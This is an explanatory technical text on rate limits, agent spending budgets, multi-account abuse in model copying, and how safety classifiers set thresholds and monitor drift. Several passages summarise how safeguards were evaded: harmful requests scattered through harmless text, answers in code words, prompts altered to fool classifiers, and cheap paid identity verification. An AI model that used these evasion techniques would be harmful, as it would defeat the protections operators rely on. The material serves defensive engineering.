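Anthropic uses token buckets for its per-minute limits and calendar months for its spending caps. This makes sense because a burst of requests can overload servers within seconds, while budgets follow the calendar. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's use can grow, by allowing a set amount per minute above the customer's recent peak. This would slow a thief who takes over a little-used API key, though the thief could still reach the ordinary limit by increasing use gradually.

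### Sizing a limit from harmless traffic

To choose the size of a limit, an operator can record how much each harmless account uses per day and set the limit at a high percentile of those amounts. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of harmless account-days would exceed the limit. With 10,000 harmless accounts, that means refusing roughly 100 customers a day, possibly the same ones every day.

The percentile chosen can matter a great deal. In the illustrative example, about 180 accounts, or 1.8%, are heavy. If every typical account spends exactly $0.80 a day and every heavy one $12, the 98th percentile is $0.80 and the 99th is $12. A limit at the 98th percentile would refuse 560 of each heavy account's 600 daily requests. Together, those refusals would block about a fifth of all traffic and save roughly $2,000 a day.

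Real traffic can be even more lopsided. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of models in commercial use, includes a workload in which 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A limit that spares 98% of clients could disrupt most of that traffic. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users on their platform may be automated applications or services that pass on other people's requests, in which case a refusal could affect many people at once. Setting separate percentiles for different plans or types of customer avoids some of this harm.

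Past use can also mislead. If a $20 cap is already in force, no account will show spending much above $20, even if its user wanted to spend more. Undetected abuse inflates the percentile. Use also changes over time. During the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs grew longer and outputs shorter, so a token limit that suited the first month may not have suited the last.

A limit per run is harder to set than one per account. *SMetric* (2026) found that the top 25% of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens in two sets of production traffic. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. When the same model repeated a problem, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, but could be up to 30 times as high.

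An operator also cannot rely on experts or the models themselves to estimate how many tokens a task will need. Experts' ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to token use. The models' forecasts were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

Bai and colleagues found that, on the same problem, accuracy stopped improving beyond the second-cheapest of the four runs. This suggests that a moderate cap would sacrifice fewer successes than its effect on spending implies. It would still sacrifice some, because stopping an expensive run halfway doesn't turn it into a cheap one that succeeds.

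### From a statistical estimate to a fixed budget

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, estimate what harmless tasks need and then enforce the result as a hard quota. They divide each task into subtasks in advance and set a token budget for each subtask as follows:

1. They run the agent on harmless training tasks and record how many tokens each subtask needs, including room for the longest reply the model may give.
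2. They take the most demanding subtask of each task and find the 95th percentile across tasks.
3. They repeat the estimate with a fifth of the tasks left out at a time, compare it with what those tasks needed, and adjust it to cover about 95% of them.
4. When a subtask starts, they take the larger of this estimate and the highest possible cost of its first call, then add 2%.

The program that runs the agent grants this budget once, and a retry or restart doesn't renew it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment may not cover new tasks. They had only 23 training tasks for airline customer service, so the third step amounts to covering the worst of them. A bad estimate makes the budget too tight or too loose, but the agent still can't exceed it.

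They tested the method on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, against an agent that followed the same plan without budgets. The budgets had little effect on harmless tasks. With a Qwen model, both agents succeeded 76% of the time. With a DeepSeek model, the success rate was 86% with budgets and 83% without. Average token use differed by less than 2%.

Under attack, the budgets saved more when the attack pushed token use further above normal. With Qwen, very large tool results raised the unprotected agent's use to about 913,000 tokens per task, and the budgets cut this by 77% while success fell by 3 percentage points. When the attacker instead added misleading material up to four times per task, the budgets cut token use by 22.5% and success fell from 57% to 43%. False timeout errors barely raised token use, and the budgets cut it by 5%.

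The system also reserves 10% of a run's tokens to resume interrupted subtasks. Under the three attacks, the task success rate was between 55% and 64% with this reserve, compared with between 21% and 31% with budgets alone.

### One user with many accounts

Someone with *k* accounts, each with a limit of *L*, can use *k* × *L* in total. On the invented assistant, where the limit is $20 a day per account, someone with 50 accounts can use $1,000 a day.

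In model copying, *k* can get large. In its February 2026 report on the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic describes a network reselling access that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed copying requests with those of other customers and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

Anthropic has since accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts and making more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If all of those exchanges went through the 5,380 accounts, each account averaged about 46 a day. A typical account on the invented assistant sends 40 a day, so no reasonable limit per account would have caught them.

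Many people can also share one account. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026) describes relays that pool accounts and issue their own keys to customers. The provider sees only the relay, so it can't easily tell how much any one person uses.

An operator can respond by grouping accounts that appear to belong together and giving the group a joint limit. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Grouping relies on inference and can be wrong, since fifty honest developers may share a company card. A simpler measure is to set low starting limits. Anthropic gives some new organizations less than its standard allowance and raises it as they build up a history, which makes a new account less useful.

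Identity checks go further, but they reduce privacy and access. Anthropic asks some users for an original government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, processes these, and Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions when it asks for proof. People who lack a suitable document, or have good reason not to hand one over, lose access, and somebody has to keep the collected data safe.

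The checks are also fairly cheap to get around. Cheng reports in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* that intermediaries pay people roughly $1 to $3 to open and verify accounts for others. At $3 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $72,000, a small sum for a company that trains AI models. Identity checks probably do more to deter individuals who want a second free allowance.

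Cloudflare has explored anonymous credentials, which let users prove that they have some allowance left without revealing who they are. These would reduce the harm to privacy, but the issuer must still prevent one person from collecting many of them.

A reasonable compromise is to ask for identification only above a modest level of use. If the invented assistant allowed unverified accounts $2 of use a day, or about 100 requests, its typical users would never need to show an ID. But someone with 24,000 unverified accounts could collect 16 million answers in a week.

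## Enforcing the limit before the money is spent

Spending can often exceed a hard quota, because the gate can record a call's cost only when the call ends. Until then, the gate checks every new request against the old total.

Suppose an account on the invented coding assistant has $1 left of its $20, and an agent starts 50 calls at once. At the illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 5,000 input tokens and up to 39,000 output tokens can cost $0.40. The gate checks each call against the same $1 balance and lets all 50 through. If each costs the full $0.40, the account spends $20, an overshoot (spending beyond the limit before enforcement takes effect) of $19. If the agent had made the calls one at a time, the overshoot would have stayed below $0.40, because the gate would have refused the next call once the total passed the limit.

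Some commercial gateways have this weakness. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that its gateway records the cost of a request after the request completes, so a burst of simultaneous requests "can briefly exceed the limit before enforcement catches up". Even a brief excess can be large, because an agent can start 50 calls in well under a second. Cloudflare also describes its cost tracking as a best-effort estimate and refers customers to their provider's dashboard for exact amounts.

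Khan tested five common ways of holding an agent to a two-cent budget while it kept retrying a failed step. All five overshot the budget in all 30 trials. Three limited steps or turns, and in a related test such limits let the cost reach about fourteen times the budget. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call, so they stopped one call too late. Khan's own program never overshot because it refused any call that could cost more than the remaining budget.

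### Reserving the highest possible cost

Khan's program uses a reservation: it sets aside a call's highest possible cost before the call and returns the unused part afterwards. In pseudocode:

```
highest = input_tokens × input_price + max_output_tokens × output_price

in one atomic operation:
    if spent + reserved + highest > limit: refuse the request
    reserved = reserved + highest

call the model with max_output_tokens as its output limit
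actual = the cost of the call

in one atomic operation:
    reserved = reserved − highest
    spent = spent + actual
```

"Atomic" means no other request can read or change the counter partway through the operation. Otherwise, all 50 calls could pass the check before any of them reserved anything.

With $1 left, the gate now admits two of the 50 calls and reserves $0.80. It refuses the other 48, because the remaining $0.20 can't cover another $0.40. If the two calls cost the average $0.02 each, the gate returns $0.76 and the account has $0.96 left.

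The gate also needs a rule for calls whose cost is never reported, for example because the connection broke. Khan notes that the provider's final usage report may also never arrive if a user cancels an answer midway. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, the gateway saves each reservation to durable storage before it sends the call, and keeps the money reserved until it can establish what happened. Releasing the money immediately would be risky, because the provider may have done the work and charged for it. An operator has to check these reservations against the provider's bill periodically and clear them, or they will gradually use up the allowance.

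Model providers use the same method to protect their own capacity. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output from the customer's quota at the start, adjusts the deduction while the model writes, and returns the unused tokens at the end. Microsoft's documentation for the data platform Databricks also describes reserving output capacity in advance.

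### When spending cannot exceed the cap

Let *r* be the amount the gate reserves for a call and *c* its actual cost. The gate admits a call only if the total spent and reserved, including the new *r*, stays within the limit *L*. When the call ends, *c* replaces *r* in that total. If *c* ≤ *r* for every call, this replacement never raises the total, so spending never exceeds *L*.

This depends on four conditions:

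- The gate never underestimates the input tokens or the prices.
- The provider never charges for more output than the limit set in the call.
- The usage report is never lower than the bill.
- All programs that share the limit use one counter.

When these four conditions held, Khan's program stayed within its budget in 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness in the model's output, but any of the four can fail.

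Input tokens are hard to estimate because providers split text into tokens differently and may add text of their own, such as expanded tool descriptions. Khan estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes. For Anthropic's models, the estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on complicated tool descriptions, so Khan doubles it. This leaves only a small margin for error, which a new way of splitting text could use up without warning.

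Prices change too. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 version. A gate still using the old prices would count each Luna call at about five times its cost, so it would cut off a user with a $20 cap after about $4 of real spending. That would annoy the user but keep spending within the budget, whereas missing a price rise can let spending exceed the cap.

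### Hidden reasoning and the output limit

Khan treats the hidden tokens of reasoning models, which providers bill as output, as the main exception to the guarantee. They can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer, and Khan assumes the output limit does not cover them. If so, the gate could not calculate a call's maximum cost from that limit.

The large providers' current documentation contradicts this assumption. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the output limit as a hard cap on thinking and answer combined, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says its limit also covers both. A reply on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 pro*, says the same of that model. In October 2025, however, Anthropic's *extended thinking* still allowed a model that reasoned between tool calls to exceed the output limit, up to its whole context window of 200,000 tokens. Operators of older models should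 check the rules for each one.

Providers also offer settings for how much reasoning a model does, but these can't replace the output limit. Anthropic describes its effort setting as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. Since the output limit covers only one response, the gate has to make a new reservation for every call in a run.

Because the limit covers hidden reasoning, a model can reach it before writing any of the answer. The customer then pays for an empty response. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. At the illustrative prices, the gate would have to reserve $0.26 for a call that costs $0.02 on average.

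Operators should base the reservation on the output limit rather than on what similar calls have cost in the past, because a change of model can make past costs a poor guide. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, when a customer moves from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, the same request that used to run without thinking can start to produce thinking tokens, and charges for them. A reservation based on the output limit would still cover the call.

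### When the charge does not match the limit

A provider can stop the model at the limit and still charge for tokens beyond it. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread from July 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, several users reported this for the GPT-5.6 models. One request with a limit of 16,384 output tokens stopped after exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens and returned no answer, but the usage report listed 273,250 output tokens. Another user multiplied the total reported tokens for two of the models by the list prices, and the results matched OpenAI's bill to a tenth of a cent. That user thought a faulty counter was adding the running total again after each block of reasoning.

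These are customers' accounts, but they are detailed and others could reproduce them. One user sent the same short prompt to two models with a 4,096-token limit, and OpenAI recorded 4,096 output tokens for GPT-5.5 and 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI staff asked for the request numbers and passed the reports to a support team.

In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a customer describes a charge of about $250 for a single call. The limit was 128,000 output tokens, which would have cost about $2 at the same rate, but OpenAI charged for 16 million. No reservation based on the limit could have prevented that charge, but a gate can still prevent later ones. Chen and colleagues' system stops the run as soon as a reported cost exceeds the reservation. The customer made several hundred such calls and lost thousands of dollars, so a rule like this would have prevented most of the loss,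 provided the calls did not all run at the same time.

If a usage report is too low, the gate returns money that the account has already spent. In *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results*, a customer says the usage report showed no output tokens while OpenAI's cost export showed charges of $212.40. The operator's own software can cause the same problem. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a user's outdated Google library listed 1,107 input tokens and 1,193 output tokens, but a total of 4,598. The missing 2,298 were probably hidden reasoning. A gate that added up the listed parts would have recorded about half of the tokens.

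Khan simulated the effect with 1,000 sessions on a budget of two cents, using reservations and costs from real calls. With accurate reports, no session overshot its budget. When the simulated provider reported half of the true usage, 666 sessions overshot, and the average excess was 13.9% of the budget. When it reported a fifth, every session overshot, by 138% on average. Correcting the counter against the true bill after every third call reduced the number of overshooting sessions to 593 and the average excess to 22.9%. An operator can do that only if the provider publishes its charges quickly enough.

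### The price of caution

The gate blocked 48 of the 50 calls in the example, although the account could have covered all 50 at the average cost of $0.02 each, or $1 in total.

Khan's default estimator typically reserves four to six times what a call costs. Over 5,190 calls, the mean ratio was 6.2 and the median 2.5, so a minority of very large reservations raises the mean. In a small live test with 40 tasks and a $0.05 budget, the program served 22 tasks and refused 18. It had spent $0.0404, but the next reservation exceeded the remaining budget.

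Reserving six times what a call actually costs hardly matters for an account with a $20 cap that makes one call at a time, since a two-cent call ties up 12 cents for a few seconds. It matters much more when the budget is small or an agent makes many calls in parallel.

Khan's adaptive estimator lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without adding delay. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer lowered reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The count covers only the input, because the answer's length isn't known in advance. Such a close match therefore probably requires answers that come near their output limit or account for little of the cost.

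Setting a realistic output limit is an easier improvement. AWS's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock* describes a request to Claude Sonnet with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. If the customer doesn't set a limit, Bedrock assumes the model's maximum of 64,000 output tokens and reserves 65,000 tokens for a call that uses 1,100. For the invented assistant, lowering the output limit from 39,000 tokens to 4,000 would cut the reservation from $0.40 to $0.05, so the gate could admit 20 of the 50 calls at once instead of two. The operator has to weigh this against the risk of cutting off long answers, or of paying for reasoning that hits the limit before the model produces an answer.

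The gate can also hold calls in a queue instead of refusing them immediately. When each two-cent call ends, most of the $0.40 reserved for it becomes available again. In the original example, 31 of the 50 calls would run before the balance fell below $0.40.

A gate can also let the model start answering and stop it when the money runs out. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a version in which Bedrock counts output tokens as the model generates them and ends the answer if the customer reaches the output quota. The customer then gets only the beginning of an answer, which may be useful for an essay but useless for code.

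### One budget in several places

Careful reservations do not prevent overspending if several programs keep separate counts of the same budget. Microsoft found this bug in its TokenOps system. In its test, a research agent and a summarizing agent ran in separate processes and were supposed to share $2 for one run. Each process kept its own counter in memory, starting at zero, so the agents could spend $2 each, or $4 together, while every local check passed. The system also passed all of Microsoft's tests. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count to one ledger that both agents read and update.

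The error grows with the number of processes. If the invented assistant ran on ten servers with separate counters, someone whose requests reached all ten could spend $200 a day under a $20 cap.

A shared counter still fails if programs check it at one moment and update it at another. Khan tested this with a main agent that handed work to three helpers at the same time. The budget was 60 units of a thousandth of a cent, each helper's call cost 23 units, and the versions with reservations set aside 31 units per call. Khan ran each version 30 times:

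| How the helpers used the budget | Budget | Helpers that ran | Units spent | Trials with overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, each helper checked the budget, waited for the model, and only then recorded the cost, so all three checks happened while the budget was still at 60. The lock made checking and reserving one atomic step, as in the pseudocode above. Another locked version, written in a different programming language and tested with a much cheaper prompt, didn't overshoot either.

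Khan ran the 30 trials at the model's most predictable setting, so they are close to one trial repeated. They show how the error happens but not how often. The 11 entries involving delegation in Khan's catalogue of overruns suggest that it also happens outside the laboratory. The unlocked version would have stayed within any budget of 69 units or more, so a team could easily test it with a generous budget and never see the problem.

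The versions that stayed within the budget also got less done. With the lock, one helper ran and the program refused the other two, though a second could have run after the first finished (23 + 31 = 54). When Khan split the 60 units in advance, each helper received 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none ran.

Khan's main program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or uses it after handing it over. A programmer therefore can't introduce this error by forgetting a lock, which is an advantage for teams that already use Rust. Other teams can use the locked version in Python, a more common language for building agents, since it kept to the budget just as well.

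### A strict shared counter or a local copy

When agents run on several machines, they all need access to the shared counter, and every check of it requires a network request. Microsoft therefore offers two modes. In the strict mode, TokenOps reads the shared count before each call. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared count just after the call, which is faster but can leave other machines with an outdated total. Even the strict mode prevents overshoot only if the shared store checks the balance and makes the reservation in one step.

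The delay is usually minor compared with a model call that takes several seconds. A bigger drawback is that the shared counter can break down. The gate must then either fail open, which means allowing requests without counting them, or fail closed, which means refusing them all. (An operator faces the same choice when a classifier gives no verdict.)

If the counter goes down for ten minutes, failing closed would turn away about 3,500 requests to the invented assistant, while failing open would let the earlier thief, who spends $1,440 an hour, take about $240. Failing open for a few minutes looks like the better choice for this operator, as long as the model provider enforces its own cap. It becomes a bad choice if an attacker can bring the counter down on purpose.

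With local copies, an account can exceed its limit by roughly what it can spend between two updates, plus the cost of calls still in progress. The thief spends $0.40 a second, so if the servers exchanged totals every five seconds, the delay would add about $2 to the $20 cap, which most operators could accept. The same delay would make a $2 budget for a single run nearly useless, because 50 parallel calls at up to $0.40 each could cost $20 before the first update. Small budgets and bursts of parallel calls therefore need the strict counter.

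Khan outlines a compromise in which a central service allocates part of the allowance to each server. The server can spend that part without further checks, then requests more when it runs out. If ten servers each received $1 at a time, the account could never spend more than $20 in total, and the servers could keep working for a while if the central service failed. But one server might reject a request while the other nine still had up to $9 unspent between them. Khan has not tested this design in production.

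## Turning a classifier's score into a decision

A classifier's score is only an estimate, so the operator has to decide how high it must be to justify a refusal. If the score is a probability, a simple formula gives this threshold.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often requests with those scores are harmful. About 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 should be harmful, and about 90% of those it scores at 0.9.

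### A threshold based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm a miss does, and *B* the cost of refusing a harmless request. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* · *H*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *B*. Refusing is cheaper when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *B*

Adding *p* · *B* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *H* gives the threshold:

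*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the hypothetical coding assistant $1 in annoyance and lost business. If a miss does $9 of damage, the gate should refuse any request with more than a 10% probability of being harmful. If a miss does $9,999 of damage, it should refuse above 0.01%. A threshold of 0.8 would make sense only if a wrong refusal were four times as bad as a miss. Few operators believe that, and those who use such a threshold can defend it only because their scores are not really probabilities.

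*B* is fairly easy to estimate from complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but *H* is much harder because the worst harms are too rare to average and fall mostly on people outside the company. Harm also depends on what the requester would do with the answer and whether they could have found it elsewhere. A student may do no damage with working malware, while someone else may do millions of dollars' worth. When *H* is much larger than *B*, the threshold is roughly *B*/*H*, so a tenfold error in *H* changes the threshold about tenfold.

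*H* also varies with the type of content, which is a good reason to have several thresholds. Microsoft's Azure documentation page *content filter* describes a filter that grades the severity of hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. Customers choose the grade at which to block each category, separately for prompts and answers.

Some methods pick a threshold without an estimate of *H*. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two such methods and calls the first "optimal". That method maximizes the Youden index, which rises with the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless ones allowed, so it gives the two error rates equal weight. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, equal weight minimizes the total harm from errors only when a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. An operator who uses the index therefore implicitly assumes a value for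 *H*.

The second method sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every known harmful example, but a new harmful request may score lower and get through. A single harmless example mislabeled as harmful could also lower the threshold so far that the gate would refuse much of its ordinary traffic.

A more practical method is to fix the share of harmless requests that the gate may refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The operator then knows roughly how often the gate will refuse harmless requests, but has to measure separately how many harmful ones get through.

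### Why raw scores are often not probabilities

Many classifiers are language models that output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that these models do not directly output a probability for each class. Software has to derive the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible label words. A score of 0.9 for "unsafe" may not mean that the label is correct 90% of the time.

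The usual measure of the difference is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it. If a bin has an average confidence of 90% but 75% of its verdicts are correct, its gap is 0.15.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error, at 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. But the largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, so an operator can't infer good calibration from good ranking.

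Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a program that gives every request a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated and catches nothing.

Moving the threshold can have almost no effect on a classifier that reasons before answering, because few of its scores fall between 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such classifier's scores were at 0 or 1, probably because it had reached a verdict before writing the label. With false flags limited to 1% of harmless material, the classifier kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful material it catches.

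A version that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, cut this to 1.5%. It is an easy way to correct scores that are too extreme, but it can't restore distinctions that the scores have lost.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the invented assistant's requests is harmful. Its 500,000 daily requests then include 50 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 49 of them if it misses 2%. It also raises about 2,500 false flags a day, so only 49 of roughly 2,549 flags, or about 2%, are correct.

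| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Harmless | 2,500 | 497,450 | 499,950 |

The classifier is still informative, since a flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 2%. By the cost formula, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 51 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is plausible for malware but not for mild rudeness. Suspending every flagged account would be much harder to justify, because a heavy user who sends 600 harmless requests a day would get three false flags a day.

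The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are, which varies with who uses the service. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same classifier would catch 4,900 of 5,000 harmful requests and raise about 2,475 false flags, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. A vendor who tests the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests can report that over 99% of its flags are correct, but an operator who buys it may find that 98% of its flags are wrong if harmful requests are rare on their service.

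A score that was well calibrated on test data can also be wrong in deployment if harmful texts are rarer there. Lek and colleagues, for example, trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts and convert LLaDA-Guard's score to a probability by assuming that both are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is harmful. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the operator has to multiply those odds by 1/9,999, which gives a probability of about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100.

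The correction requires an estimate of how common harmful requests are, which the operator can't get from the flags alone. People can label a random sample, but 10,000 requests would contain only one harmful request on average. Labeling extra requests from the high-scoring range, then weighting the results by each score range's share of traffic, gives a better estimate for the same effort.

### Error rates and running costs

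Anthropic's system has some of the lowest published error rates, but only for a narrow range of harm. The first version, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Attackers got around it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless unless read with the question.

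Cunningham and colleagues therefore check each answer together with its question, in two stages:

1. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it processes text. This costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

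The probe can use a low threshold because a false flag at this stage only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. On the invented assistant's traffic, those rates would mean 27,500 second checks and 250 refusals a day. If the system caught 49 of the 50 harmful requests, at least four fifths of its refusals would be wrong.

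The drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, and two intermediate versions refused slightly less often than the final one. The reduction in computing is more impressive, since the final system needs 3.5% as much as that older implementation.

Refusal rates don't measure how many attacks a classifier misses. To look for missed attacks, Anthropic had people spend about 1,700 hours trying to get answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four weaknesses, so luck may explain part of the difference. In a separate test on stored attacks, the best probe alone missed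 about 1.4%.

Other classifiers make many more errors, particularly on harms they were not built to detect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's 2024 classifier for harmful content. The classifier did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hostile instructions for an agent, than on a curated set of violations. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) instead asked general-purpose models to rate the risk of 49 prompts altered to fool a different classifier.

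| Classifier | Harmful material | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Stored attacks | 0.1% | 1.4% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 | Curated violations | 9% | 15% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Llama Guard 3 | Hostile instructions to agents | 10% | 46% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| GPT-5.1 | Altered prompts | 0.6% | 6% | Leong |
| GPT-4o mini | Altered prompts | 0.7% | 16% | Leong |

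The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the classifiers, but they show how much a rate depends on the test material. Language matters too. GPT-4o mini missed 37% of the altered prompts in Spanish.

Vocabulary can also cause false flags. Lek and colleagues tested classifiers on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. Programmers routinely write about killing processes and executing code, so the operator of a coding assistant should measure false flags on its own traffic.

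General-purpose models can check requests cheaply. In Leong's test, 1,000 calls cost $0.033 with GPT-4o mini and $0.30 with GPT-5.1. At those rates, checking 500,000 requests a day would cost about $17 or $150, compared with a model bill of $10,000. But Leong's prompts were short, and checking the assistant's average 5,000-token input in full would cost considerably more.

### When the traffic changes

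An operator sets a threshold using one collection of requests, then applies it to later requests. If users switch to another language or attackers find a new trick, the error rates can change without any visible fault.

Leong tested a way to notice this from the scores alone:

1. Store a set of scores from normal traffic.
2. Keep the latest 100 or 200 scores in a sliding window.
3. Compare the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each possible score, it takes the share of each set at or below that score, and it reports the largest difference between those shares.
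4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit chosen from streams of normal traffic.

Each of 800 trials fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every trial. Leong counted 694 trials, or 86.8%, as valid detections. In the other 106, the monitor had also raised an alarm too early or on an unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change, or seven seconds at the invented assistant's traffic.

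This was an easy test, because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation of smaller changes, the monitor reliably detected harmful prompts only when they made up 20% of the traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over time did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts. For the invented assistant, 4% is 20,000 harmful requests a day, 400 times the usual number. Neither monitor would detect a rise from 50 to 500 a day.

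False alarms are a more immediate problem. Depending on the classifier, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams. The assistant handles 500,000 prompts a day, the equivalent of 1,000 such streams, so the operator could expect roughly 20 to 95 false alarms daily. On a more varied mix of harmless prompts, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the alarm limit on that mix.

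The monitor also fails against an attacker who targets the classifier directly. When Leong streamed prompts that had been altered to get safe scores from one classifier, that classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 trials. Comparing the classifier's scores with a second classifier's worked better, exposing 76% to 94% of such prompts, depending on the second classifier.

Leong also tried using conformal prediction to adjust decisions automatically after an alarm. For each request, this method considers the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and keeps each one that fits about as well as the correct labels did on stored examples. If exactly one label remains, the gate can act on it. Otherwise the system abstains. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new traffic, which shifts the cutoff for keeping a label.

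The aim was to keep the correct label at least 90% of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, a small classifier called DeBERTa fell from 91% to about 40%, and the adjustment brought it back to 79%. The adjustment did little for the other three classifiers. The software separated the old examples from the new traffic so perfectly that it gave every old example the same minimum weight, leaving no basis for an adjustment. For one type of change, Leong largely fixed this in two of the three by compressing each text's internal representation to 32 numbers.

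Even that success is hard to interpret, because a system can keep the correct label more often by keeping both labels, and Leong did not measure how often it abstained. For now, when an alarm goes off, an operator would do better to have people label a sample of recent requests and then reset the threshold by hand.

### When the guarded model changes

A threshold can also go wrong when the requests stay the same. A probe like Anthropic's reads the internal numbers of the model it guards, and a new version of that model produces different numbers. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probes or their thresholds.

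In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. A similar rise would raise the invented assistant's false flags from 2,500 a day to more than 37,000. The probes' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, so a team that checks only the ranking would miss the problem.

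To restore the probe's false-positive rate, the operator runs a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report this repair, it returned the rate to its target without new labels.

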